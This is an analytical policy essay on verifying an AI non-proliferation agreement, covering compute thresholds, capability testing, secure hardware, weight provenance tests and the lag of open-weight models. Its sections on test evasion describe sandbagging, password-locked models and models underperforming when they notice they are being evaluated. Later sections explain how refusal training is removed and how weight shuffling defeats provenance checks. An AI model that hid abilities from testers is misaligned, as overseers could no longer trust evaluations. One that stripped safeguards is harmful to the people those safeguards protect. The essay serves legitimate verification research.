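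*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of three types of nuclear agreement, is fairly optimistic about verifying AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips. It concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparation includes developing affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and setting up a partial inspection system that governments could quickly extend if they found the political will. Because this conclusion is about large-scale computing, it gives much less reason for optimism about a stolen model file.

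Wasil and colleagues compared five agreements: the IAEA's safeguards, the START treaties on American and Russian missiles, the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use technology. They conclude that strong verification is essential, and contrast the agreements that have inspections with the biological convention, which has none. I think their conclusion is a plausible reading of five cases rather than a finding, since Iran and Syria deceived inspectors for years.

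Inspection can depend heavily on good relations. Under the START treaties, American and Soviet inspectors could at one time keep a round-the-clock watch outside each other's missile plants. Russia halted inspections under the last of these treaties in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. A protocol between Washington and Beijing could break down in the same way. It could also be hard to update. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement must agree unanimously to change its lists of controlled goods, and Russia has used that rule to hold up revisions. A list of AI models covered by a protocol would need updating far more often.

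### A copied file leaves no shortage

Material accounting can detect the theft of 8 kg of plutonium because the theft reduces the stock by 8 kg, which a good enough measurement will show. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so the material unaccounted for is zero, and even a perfect inventory of the declared sites would not detect the theft.

Other parts of the nuclear system depend on the same property. The IAEA can tolerate small errors because a few missing grams don't make a bomb, whereas one complete copy of the weights is the whole model. It sets its monthly and yearly detection goals on the assumption that a thief still has slow industrial work to do, but someone with a stolen model and suitable chips ready might be running it the same day. Police who recover stolen uranium can weigh it to check whether any is still missing, but they can't tell from a seized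 drive how many copies the thief made first.

Seals and cameras are still somewhat useful, because they can record that somebody opened a cabinet or connected a device. Those records would be evidence about access to the file, but inspectors could not do a count afterwards to determine whether an anomaly was innocent.

### Whether biological weapons are the better comparison

Biology presents some of the same difficulties. A thief who takes a trace of a bacterial culture can grow more, and the laboratory's own stock soon grows back. The equipment is small and has ordinary uses. On this view, the right precedent for AI is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 and has no formal verification system.

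The Biological Weapons Convention has a discouraging record. Wasil and colleagues describe Biopreparat, a secret Soviet programme that employed more than 50,000 people and produced enormous quantities of anthrax and smallpox while the Soviet Union was a member of the convention. The West learned the programme's true extent from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. Members send each other annual reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but a state hiding a weapons programme can lie in them.

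It is unclear from the convention's history whether verification was impossible or governments decided against it. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection protocol. Wasil and colleagues give two reasons: inspections might expose companies' secrets, and they wouldn't work, because a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities", as the American ambassador Donald Mahley put it. Both objections could be true of the same protocol, and both would come up again over AI.

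The comparison fits the theft clause well but fits independent training badly, because nobody can train a frontier model in a small laboratory with ordinary equipment. Even in biology, inspectors have sometimes found a way round the copying problem. UN inspectors in Iraq after the Gulf War could not count the bacteria, so they tracked growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. They discovered that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of it, of which its hospitals could have used only a small fraction. Iraq could not account for the rest, and in July 1995 it admitted to having had an offensive biological weapons programme. For AI, the nearest equivalent to growth medium is the supply of advanced chips.

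## Deciding which models are above the threshold

All five clauses of the draft treaty apply only to covered models, so nobody can verify compliance until the two governments agree which models are covered. They could set the threshold by training compute, or by a dangerous capability such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Compute is easier to check, but people are worried about capability.

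### Counting operations

An outsider can estimate a model's training compute from machinery and time:

operations = chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds

A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 30,000 advanced chips for 100 days if each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. An inspector with the developer's records can also estimate the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training text. Training takes roughly six operations for each active weight and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. A model with a trillion active weights and 17 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 10^26, operations. If the estimates from the chips and the model disagree, the inspector can ask the developer why.

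Without those records, estimates can be far off. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos, quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that training the model took around 10^27 operations. Greenblatt reasoned from Anthropic's overall supply of computing power. But a company also uses that supply for experiments, generating training data and serving customers, and an outsider can't easily tell how much went into one model.

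The most common legal threshold is 10^26 operations. The Biden administration introduced it in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have since put it into law. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 and presumes that general-purpose models above it pose systemic risk. A developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

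The higher threshold, 10^26 operations, already misses some frontier models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high. If the protocol used this threshold, a developer could publish the weights of some of the world's most capable models without violating the protocol.

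### How cheaper training moves the line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of ability. They then assumed that

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's ability, *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much ability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the training recipe. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average *k* of 0.168, because the models within each generation shared a recipe and differed mainly in size. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

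The estimate is rough, since the value of *k* comes from only 12 models and the plausible range for the yearly gain runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. Even the slower rates would make a fixed threshold outdated fairly quickly. The table starts with an ability that needs 10^26 operations today.

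| Yearly gain | Needed in one year | Needed in two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 4× | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |

At the sixfold rate, moving the line from 10^26 to the European 10^25 would buy 15 months.

Meanwhile, the threshold covers a growing number of models it wasn't meant to cover. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of those models will be large but unremarkable by then.

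The count also leaves out some sources of ability. One is distillation, so Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate. Another is computation used after training, since many recent models do better when they use more of it on each answer.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and hold at each limit until they could monitor and understand their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower number is better. Kaplan objected that it doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, says that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss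 than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902), but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is more serious for a treaty. A developer can make its loss look higher than it should be, for instance by changing how the last part of training runs, with almost no harm to the finished product. To make a model score badly on tests of ability, the developer must either sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor is more likely to catch that lie than an inflated loss.

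### The American export rule of January 2025

The United States has tried once to control frontier model weights with a compute threshold. In the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule to keep advanced models "out of the hands of malicious actors", an aim much like Bessent's. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a company needed permission to send a closed model's weights to many countries if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology.

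The rule did not control open-weight models, or any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if the closed model was above 10^26. This was reasonable, since restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. But it made the compute threshold depend partly on capability, because officials would have had to compare closed models with open ones to know which were exempt. It also let outsiders change which models were controlled. If a Chinese company had published the weights of a strong enough model, American controls on every weaker closed model would have lapsed that day.

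Nobody learned how well this would work, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Another firm's article, Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, notes that BIS did not say when a replacement would come or what it would contain. No successor with a general threshold for weights seems to have appeared by December 2026. When the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, it targeted particular models rather than setting a general threshold. Two governments could similarly agree on a list of named models, which would be easy to check against but would cover only the models they both knew about.

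### Measuring what a model can do

To apply a capability threshold, the two sides would first have to choose tests. They would need to name the dangerous ability in advance and find a safe task to stand in for it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test for biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulation of the key steps, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises the success rate.

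The tests also have to be hard enough. In the statistical model that Ho and colleagues used, a benchmark separates models well only when their ability is close to its difficulty. If every model scores nearly 100%, the test can't show that any of them is below the threshold. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that developers are losing this kind of evidence, which they partly rely on to justify releasing their models.

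Next, the testers have to draw out the model's full ability. They would give it tools, allow many attempts, hire people who are good at prompting it, and train it further on the task. They would also have to undo its refusal training and remove its filters, because a model that refuses to discuss anthrax may still be able to give detailed information about it. Anyone with the weights can undo the refusals, so the clauses on publication and theft should depend on what the model can do without its protections. For hosted access, it makes more sense to test the model as customers get it. Fable 5 and Mythos could get the same result when tested without protections but different results when tested as customers get them.

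The testers also need a margin for error. Suppose the protocol covers any model that raises novices' success rate by 20 percentage points, and the testers put 50 people in each group. If about half of them succeed, the standard error of the difference is 10 points. To be 95% confident that the true effect is below 20 points, the testers would have to measure an effect below about 4 points. With 200 people in each group, they could accept anything below about 12. Small trials will therefore either place many harmless models under the protocol, if uncertain results count as above the threshold, or fail to rule out dangerous ones, if they count as below. This margin covers only sampling error, not the chance that the testers failed to draw out an ability the model has.

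Finally, testers have to return whenever somebody retrains the model or connects it to new tools. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same pretraining loss, the measure Pachocki proposed, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the company's index. That 10.5-point gain is larger than the 6.9-point lead Anthropic's best unreleased model had over its best released one in November 2026. A published model would need the widest margin, because anyone can keep improving it and nobody can recall it for another test.

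An annual inspection would be too slow for new models as well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of tasks models can complete, mostly software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold a year.

### Tests that read too low

A test is better evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that designs a working attack on a well-defended computer network has shown that it can, however hard the testers tried. A failure could mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers didn't find the right way to ask, or that something made the model do worse than it could.

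Developers can make a model underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on general questions. They also trained models to hide an ability unless the user supplied a password. A state that wanted to keep a model outside the protocol could train it the same way and give inspectors the model without the password.

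A partial remedy is to train the model further. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, found that training on a few good examples was often enough to recover the hidden ability. Inspectors would therefore want the right to train a model as well as to question it. That would be much more intrusive, and they would also need examples of the dangerous task done well, which may themselves be secret.

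Models can also underperform without being trained to. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues let models read documents implying that a high score in arithmetic would have unwelcome consequences for them, and some, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then scored lower. For this to spoil a real inspection, a model would have to recognise that it was being tested and have some reason to do badly. Current models do at least commonly recognise tests. 凤凰网 reports that, of four recent Claude models Anthropic compared, Fable 5.2 behaved best in an automated audit but also showed the most awareness of being evaluated. Kaplan concedes that this awareness makes the good result weaker evidence. The audit examined behaviour, however, and doesn't show that Fable 5.2 hides abilities.

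Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track to do what governments and companies expected of them. Since then, models have become more capable and, according to Kinniment and colleagues, harder to measure. A treaty that exempts models because they failed a capability test would rely on the weakest kind of result these tests produce.

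### Matching the tested model to the one in use

Even a perfect test is useless if the owner submits a weaker model than the one it runs. The easiest protection is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly build a different file with the same hash. The owner gives inspectors the hash of the tested weights. Later, the inspectors hash the weights on the owner's servers and check that the two hashes match. The hash reveals practically nothing about the weights.

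Hashing is mature and widely used, but it only establishes that two files are identical. A harmless update changes the hash as completely as training in virology does, so every update would need a new test unless a rule exempted small changes. The file on the server's disk also may not be the model customers are using.

Replay deals with that last problem. The owner records a sample of requests and answers, and inspectors run the same requests through the tested weights. If another model produced the answers, the results won't match. Tiny rounding differences between chips can change which word a model picks, so inspectors would compare the probabilities the model gave to each word as well as the words themselves. They also need a machine that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) call "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

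The other option is to use the chip to certify which model it is running. Some Nvidia chips can already run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed mode that keeps the machine's operator from reading or altering what is inside. The chip can sign a statement of which code and weights it has loaded, using a secret key built into the hardware. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this to be usable soon, but thought existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. That doubt is serious here because the state being inspected has the chips in its own building and can take them apart. If it extracts the key, it can sign false statements about what the chip has loaded.

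### Testing a model without seeing its weights

A confidential test has to keep the model's weights from the owner's rivals and keep the owner from seeing the questions in advance. An owner who saw the questions could train the model to fail them, and questions about weapons may be dangerous in themselves.

The current solution is to let in outsiders whom the company trusts. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), which studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research, gives an idea of the terms. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most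 informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. A reader who trusts METR still learns a lot, but Beijing probably wouldn't rely on an American organisation, nor Washington on a Chinese one.

The Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, describes a jointly verified data centre meant to avoid that problem. Engineers from both countries would check the hardware and software before anything secret was loaded. The owner would then load the encrypted weights, the tester would load the questions, and the machines would run a program both had approved. The machines would output only the result and then erase everything else.

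Limiting the size of the result strongly protects the weights. If the program may output only 1,000 scores of four bytes each, even a secretly rigged program could leak no more than 4 kilobytes through them. A terabyte of weights is 250 million times larger. The building would still need guards that both sides accept and shielding against other leaks, such as radio signals or changes in power use. Giving inspectors the right to train the model would make the approved program more complicated and harder to check for tricks.

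No such centre exists yet. The Oxford report judges that rules about computations in data centres are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including rapid efficiency gains and training spread over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most of the mechanisms they reviewed needed years of research first. They also pointed out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so a government willing to admit inspectors could start sooner.

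| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Two weight files are identical | In routine use |
| Replay | The tested model produced a sample of answers | Possible in principle, but needs a machine both sides trust |
| Secure chip | A chip has loaded the stated code and weights | On sale, but doubtful against a state |
| Embedded evaluators | What trusted outsiders saw | Beginning inside US companies |
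| Mutually verified data centre | A test result, with weights and questions kept secret | A proposal, perhaps five years off |

### A line that stays put or a line that moves

Even if the two governments could measure ability perfectly, they would still have to decide whether to keep the threshold fixed as models improve.

A fixed capability line keeps its meaning, because a model that could help a novice make a weapon in 2026 can still do it in 2028. But more people can build such a model each year. If the computation needed to reach the line costs $100 million today and the amount needed falls sixfold each year, the cost will be under $3 million in two years, even if chips get no cheaper. Dangerous models would then fall below a fixed compute line without drawing notice. A fixed capability line would still cover them, but the state's duty would get harder each year, until it was promising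 to stop thousands of groups from building models they could afford. Open-weight models, which trail the frontier, would eventually cross the line too.

Lowering the compute line each year to match the efficiency gains would run into the same difficulty, and where to set the line is already politically disputed. Since June 2026, Anthropic has been asking for American rules to apply from 10^25 operations. The investor David Sacks objected that a bill with that line would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

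The Center for Data Innovation prefers a definition that follows the frontier, so that it always covers a small number of exceptional models. That is reasonable for a regulator who wants to spare ordinary companies the paperwork, but it works badly for a promise not to spread dangerous models, because a model can fall below the threshold without becoming any safer. Fable 5 scored 169.9 on Anthropic's own index in June 2026, when the US government thought it too sensitive for foreigners to use. In September Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which scored 177.4. If the promise had covered any model within five points of the best one released, the threshold would have risen to 172.4, and Anthropic could have put the weights of Fable 5 online about three months after launching it.

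Counting unreleased models makes this worse. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 in November, which would put the threshold at 181.3. That would leave out even Fable 5.2, its best released model, which scored 179.4. A company could exempt every model it sells by privately training one stronger model. But a rule that ignored unreleased models would leave out the ones most worth stealing.

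Improved defences are a better reason to raise the threshold. For example, a model that finds weaknesses in software does less harm once most software has been repaired. Under this rule, governments would have to agree that the danger had shrunk before removing a model from the list, and a rival's progress alone would not be enough. They would surely argue about it, but they would at least be arguing about the danger the promise is meant to limit.

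Whoever revises the threshold has to keep it checkable. California's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets a useful precedent by requiring officials who review the definition of a frontier model to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model fits it.

The most promising arrangement is probably the European one with a lower compute line. Any model above, say, 10^24 operations would count as covered until its owner showed that it lacked the listed abilities. The compute line would then determine only which models to test, so its errors would matter less. The owner, who has the weights and wants the exemption, would have a reason to cooperate with the testers. On the scale used here, a claim that a model is above the capability line is *checkable*, since one good demonstration settles it, but a claim that a model is below the line is *limited* at best, because it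 depends on how hard the testers tried and how much access they had. Testers also can't examine a model that a state never discloses.

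## Checking that weights have not been published

If a developer breaks the promise by publishing a model's weights, the evidence is public. An inspector can download the weights, run the model and test it against the threshold without anyone's permission. But nobody can undo the release, because everyone who downloaded the weights has a complete copy and can pass it on.

A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to download on a one-gigabit connection. Suppose the host removes it within a day, after 1,000 people have downloaded it, and each of them has an independent 99% chance of deleting it when asked. The chance that no copy survives is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. With 100 downloads, it is still only 37%. Anyone who keeps a copy can post the file again.

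Nuclear inspectors aim to detect stolen material before it could be made into a bomb. Published weights can be detected within hours, but even that can be too late to keep the model from anyone who wants it. The check is useful mainly because a state that knows it will be caught has a reason to prevent the release.

### The inspector's routine

An inspector would start by watching the sites where developers post models. The largest, the American site Hugging Face, hosts more than two million, and Alibaba runs a Chinese equivalent, ModelScope. Software could narrow the search by flagging every new upload above, say, 100 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes even after compression to half a byte per weight, and few organisations upload files that big.

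A size filter would miss adapters, which are small files of changes that users apply to a model they already have. An adapter of a few hundred megabytes could conceivably push a public model over the threshold, so inspectors would have to test popular adapters too. They would also need to watch file-sharing networks, where leaked models have appeared before.

Inspectors next test the model's capabilities. Unlike in the visits described in the previous section, they hold the weights and can train the model as they like. OpenAI did this before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It trained the model to do as well as possible on dangerous biology and hacking tasks, and found that the model still did worse than o3, a closed model the company already sold.

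If the model is above the line, inspectors have to find out where it came from and which state is responsible. The draft clause forbids any public site to offer the weights, but no government controls every site. The clause would work better as two duties. The developer's state would have to prevent the release, and the state where the site operates would have to get the file removed within, say, 24 hours. Outsiders can check whether both duties were met by looking at when the file was uploaded and when it was removed. The publication clause is therefore *checkable* for a model well above the line. For a model near the line, the finding can't be more certain than the result of the capability test.

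### Comparing two sets of weights

A provenance test is a statistical test of whether one set of weights was derived from another. It works because training starts from random numbers, so two developers who train models of the same design end up with weights that have almost nothing in common position by position, even if they use the same text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, usually changes the weights only slightly.

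The simplest test multiplies the two sets of weights position by position, adds up the results and scales the total to lie between −1 and 1. Independent models score near 0 and a fine-tuned copy scores near 1. But a thief can defeat this test by reordering the thousands of hidden units in each layer, along with their connections. This moves almost every number in the file without changing the model's answers.

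Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use shuffling to calculate an exact error rate. They make *T* shuffled copies of one model and measure how closely each resembles the other model. If the two models started from independent random numbers, the original order has no better chance of a close match than any shuffled order. If *k* of the copies match at least as well as the original does, the probability of so close a match by accident is

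*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*T* + 1)

If none of 999 shuffled copies matches as well, *p* is 0.1%. The researchers tested the method on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, and it identified every related pair, even where one model had been heavily fine-tuned.

This version fails if the thief has already shuffled the file, so the researchers built a second test. In many current models, each hidden unit multiplies two signals, a gate and a value. The test runs text through both models and matches their hidden units twice, once by how the gates behave and once by how the values behave. A thief can shuffle the units, but each gate must stay with its own value or the model stops working. The two matchings therefore agree if the models are related, and otherwise agree only by chance. The second test gives no exact error rate, but it did trace how Meta had removed parts of Llama 3.1 8B to get the starting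 weights for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. It also still worked after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch.

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) undoes the shuffling before comparing two models. It searches for the reordering that best lines them up, then measures how similar their weight matrices are. It made no mistakes on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, and one comparison took less than 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The related pairs included models changed by long further training, by pruning and by upcycling, which copies parts of a small model to start a larger one.

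A test with a perfect score on 150 pairs could still make errors. No false alarms in 90 unrelated pairs and no misses in 60 related pairs give upper limits, at 95% confidence, of 3.3% for the false alarm rate and 4.9% for the miss rate. At a false alarm rate of 3.3%, an inspector who compared each new release with 50 covered models would expect more than one false alarm per release. The exact test is better for screening on that scale, because the inspector can set the threshold for *p* at one in a million.

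Merging, which means averaging the weights of two or more models, can also obscure a model's origin. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares how two models represent the same sentences internally, and reports that this method still works after merging, fine-tuning, pruning or shuffling. A positive result on a merged model shows that the suspected parent contributed, but not how much of the dangerous ability came from it.

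All these methods need access to the internals of both models. If the suspected parent is closed, its owner can run the comparison alone, but a rival government would then have to trust the owner's report of the result. Running the comparison in the mutually verified data centre described earlier would be one way to avoid this. The methods also fail to detect distillation, since a distilled model can start from its own random weights. Detecting distillation requires comparing the models' answers, which is a less certain test.

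### The accusation against Huawei

In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured the spread of the attention weights (which govern how a model relates words to one another) in each layer of both models, and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two patterns across layers.

Huawei's research laboratory denied that it had made Pangu by further training another company's model, and said it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. A reply on GitHub applied the same measure to other models from different companies. Baichuan2-13B, from a Chinese start-up, scored 0.86 against the same Qwen model and 0.84 against Pangu. If models with no known connection score that high, 0.927 is weak evidence of copying. Developers who choose similar designs and training methods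 may get similar patterns without sharing any weights.

The accusers had a similarity score but no reliable estimate of how often unrelated models reach it. A mistake like that between two governments could end an agreement. In this case, anyone could check the claim because both companies had published their weights.

### A release or a leak

A deliberate release is usually easy to recognise because the developer wants people to know about it and posts the files from its own account, with a licence and a technical report. The developer's home state can hardly deny responsibility, especially if it had the power to stop the release.

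Leaked weights tend to appear anonymously. Meta gave the first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a compressed model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. People noticed that it resembled the models of the French company Mistral, whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an old Mistral model. Comparing file hashes would probably not have revealed the match, because compression changes the file, but a provenance test could have.

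If a covered model leaked this way, both sides would know that somebody had broken the theft clause, though perhaps not who or when. A state could also stage a leak by publishing a model through an anonymous account and then claiming to be the victim. Provenance tests cannot distinguish a staged leak from a real one, since the weights would have the same origin in either case. The state's behaviour afterwards is better evidence, because a real victim would probably demand the file's removal, investigate, and perhaps show the other side its access logs.

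### How far behind open models are

The publication clause matters more the closer open-weight models are to the frontier. The usual way to measure the gap is to find when a closed model first reached an open model's score. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this method to an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier.

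Epoch AI used its own index, which combines many benchmarks, and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. That is 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its estimate the previous October was three months, so the gap had widened slightly.

Open models lag further behind closed ones in hacking ability, the main worry about Mythos. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a similar figure for October, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the leading open model.

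| Source | Date | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General ability, one model | 3.4 months |
| UK institute, cited by Hedlin | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
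| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, ran 19 benchmarks on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier depend heavily on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions or tuned their models to do well on them. If so, the shorter estimates understate the lag.

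### What the lag does to a fixed threshold

If open models trail closed ones by a constant *L* months and the two governments set a fixed threshold at today's frontier, open models will reach it in about *L* months unless developers stop releasing them. Setting the threshold *m* months of progress above the frontier delays this to *L* + *m* months. On Epoch's scale, 8 points correspond to about four months, so a threshold 10 points above the frontier would add roughly five months.

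If the threshold had been the hacking ability of the best closed model on the day of Bessent's announcement in May, a lag of six to seven months would mean open models reach it roughly between mid-November and mid-December. A sudden jump at the frontier makes the wait longer. When GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, it matched a model only 3.4 months old, but the best closed model, Anthropic's Fable 5, had already scored 60.

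The lag also depends on the most capable developer still willing to publish weights. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. If American companies stopped releasing weights and Chinese ones continued, *L* would barely change. If companies in both countries stopped, *L* would depend on the capabilities of developers elsewhere, who would have made no promise.

A protocol would therefore face its first real test within months of being signed, when a company that had never broken a rule wanted to publish its next model. Governments could gain time by requiring developers to submit a model's weights before posting them, for example 30 days ahead, so that inspectors could test the model while there was still only one copy to control.

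### Refusal training after publication

Refusal training does little to make publication safer, because anyone with the weights can usually remove it cheaply. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and found a single pattern that controlled refusal. When they edited the weights so that the model could no longer produce this pattern, it mostly stopped refusing and lost little ability elsewhere.

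Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusal training. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) did this to the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. Filters that check requests and answers are even easier to remove, because they are separate programs that whoever runs the model can leave out.

A more durable approach is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through training on up to 300 million tokens of such text. However, they could still use the information when somebody supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering also seems harder to apply to hacking, because the knowledge that helps an attacker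 overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

A developer that filtered its data in this way could reasonably ask for an exemption from the publication clause if testers tried hard to train the dangerous ability into its model and failed.

### Whether Washington could stop a release

American policy currently favours open release. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order allowing the government access to certain models in the 30 days before their release. In August the White House showed companies how testing under the order would work and exempted American open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, adds that only closed models with the most advanced hacking abilities would go through the voluntary review, and that open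 models might face it later if they made a breakthrough. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

The exemption puts the check in the wrong place for a non-proliferation promise. If testers find a problem in a closed model after launch, the company can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Open weights can't be recalled once others have downloaded them, so testers need to find any problem before release.

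It is uncertain whether the US government could forbid a release. The Biden administration's export rule exempted open-weight models, and although the rule remains legally in effect, the Commerce Department doesn't enforce it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. More broadly, export law excludes information that its owner has made public without restrictions. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives a practical reason for the special treatment of open weights: nobody can contain their distribution after publication.

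The department could instead write to a company before it publishes a model's weights. It did something similar in June, when it told Anthropic that foreign access to its newest models required a licence. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

Lawyers have questioned that order. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that customers of a hosted model never see its weights or source code, so the company has not released any technology to them. That objection would not help a developer who puts the weights online, but another, from the law firm Mayer Brown, might. The firm objects that the order did not identify any controlled item that the models were necessary for developing, producing or using.

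The First Amendment may also limit the government's power. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme regardless. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code because no human reads or writes them, but a developer would still make the argument.

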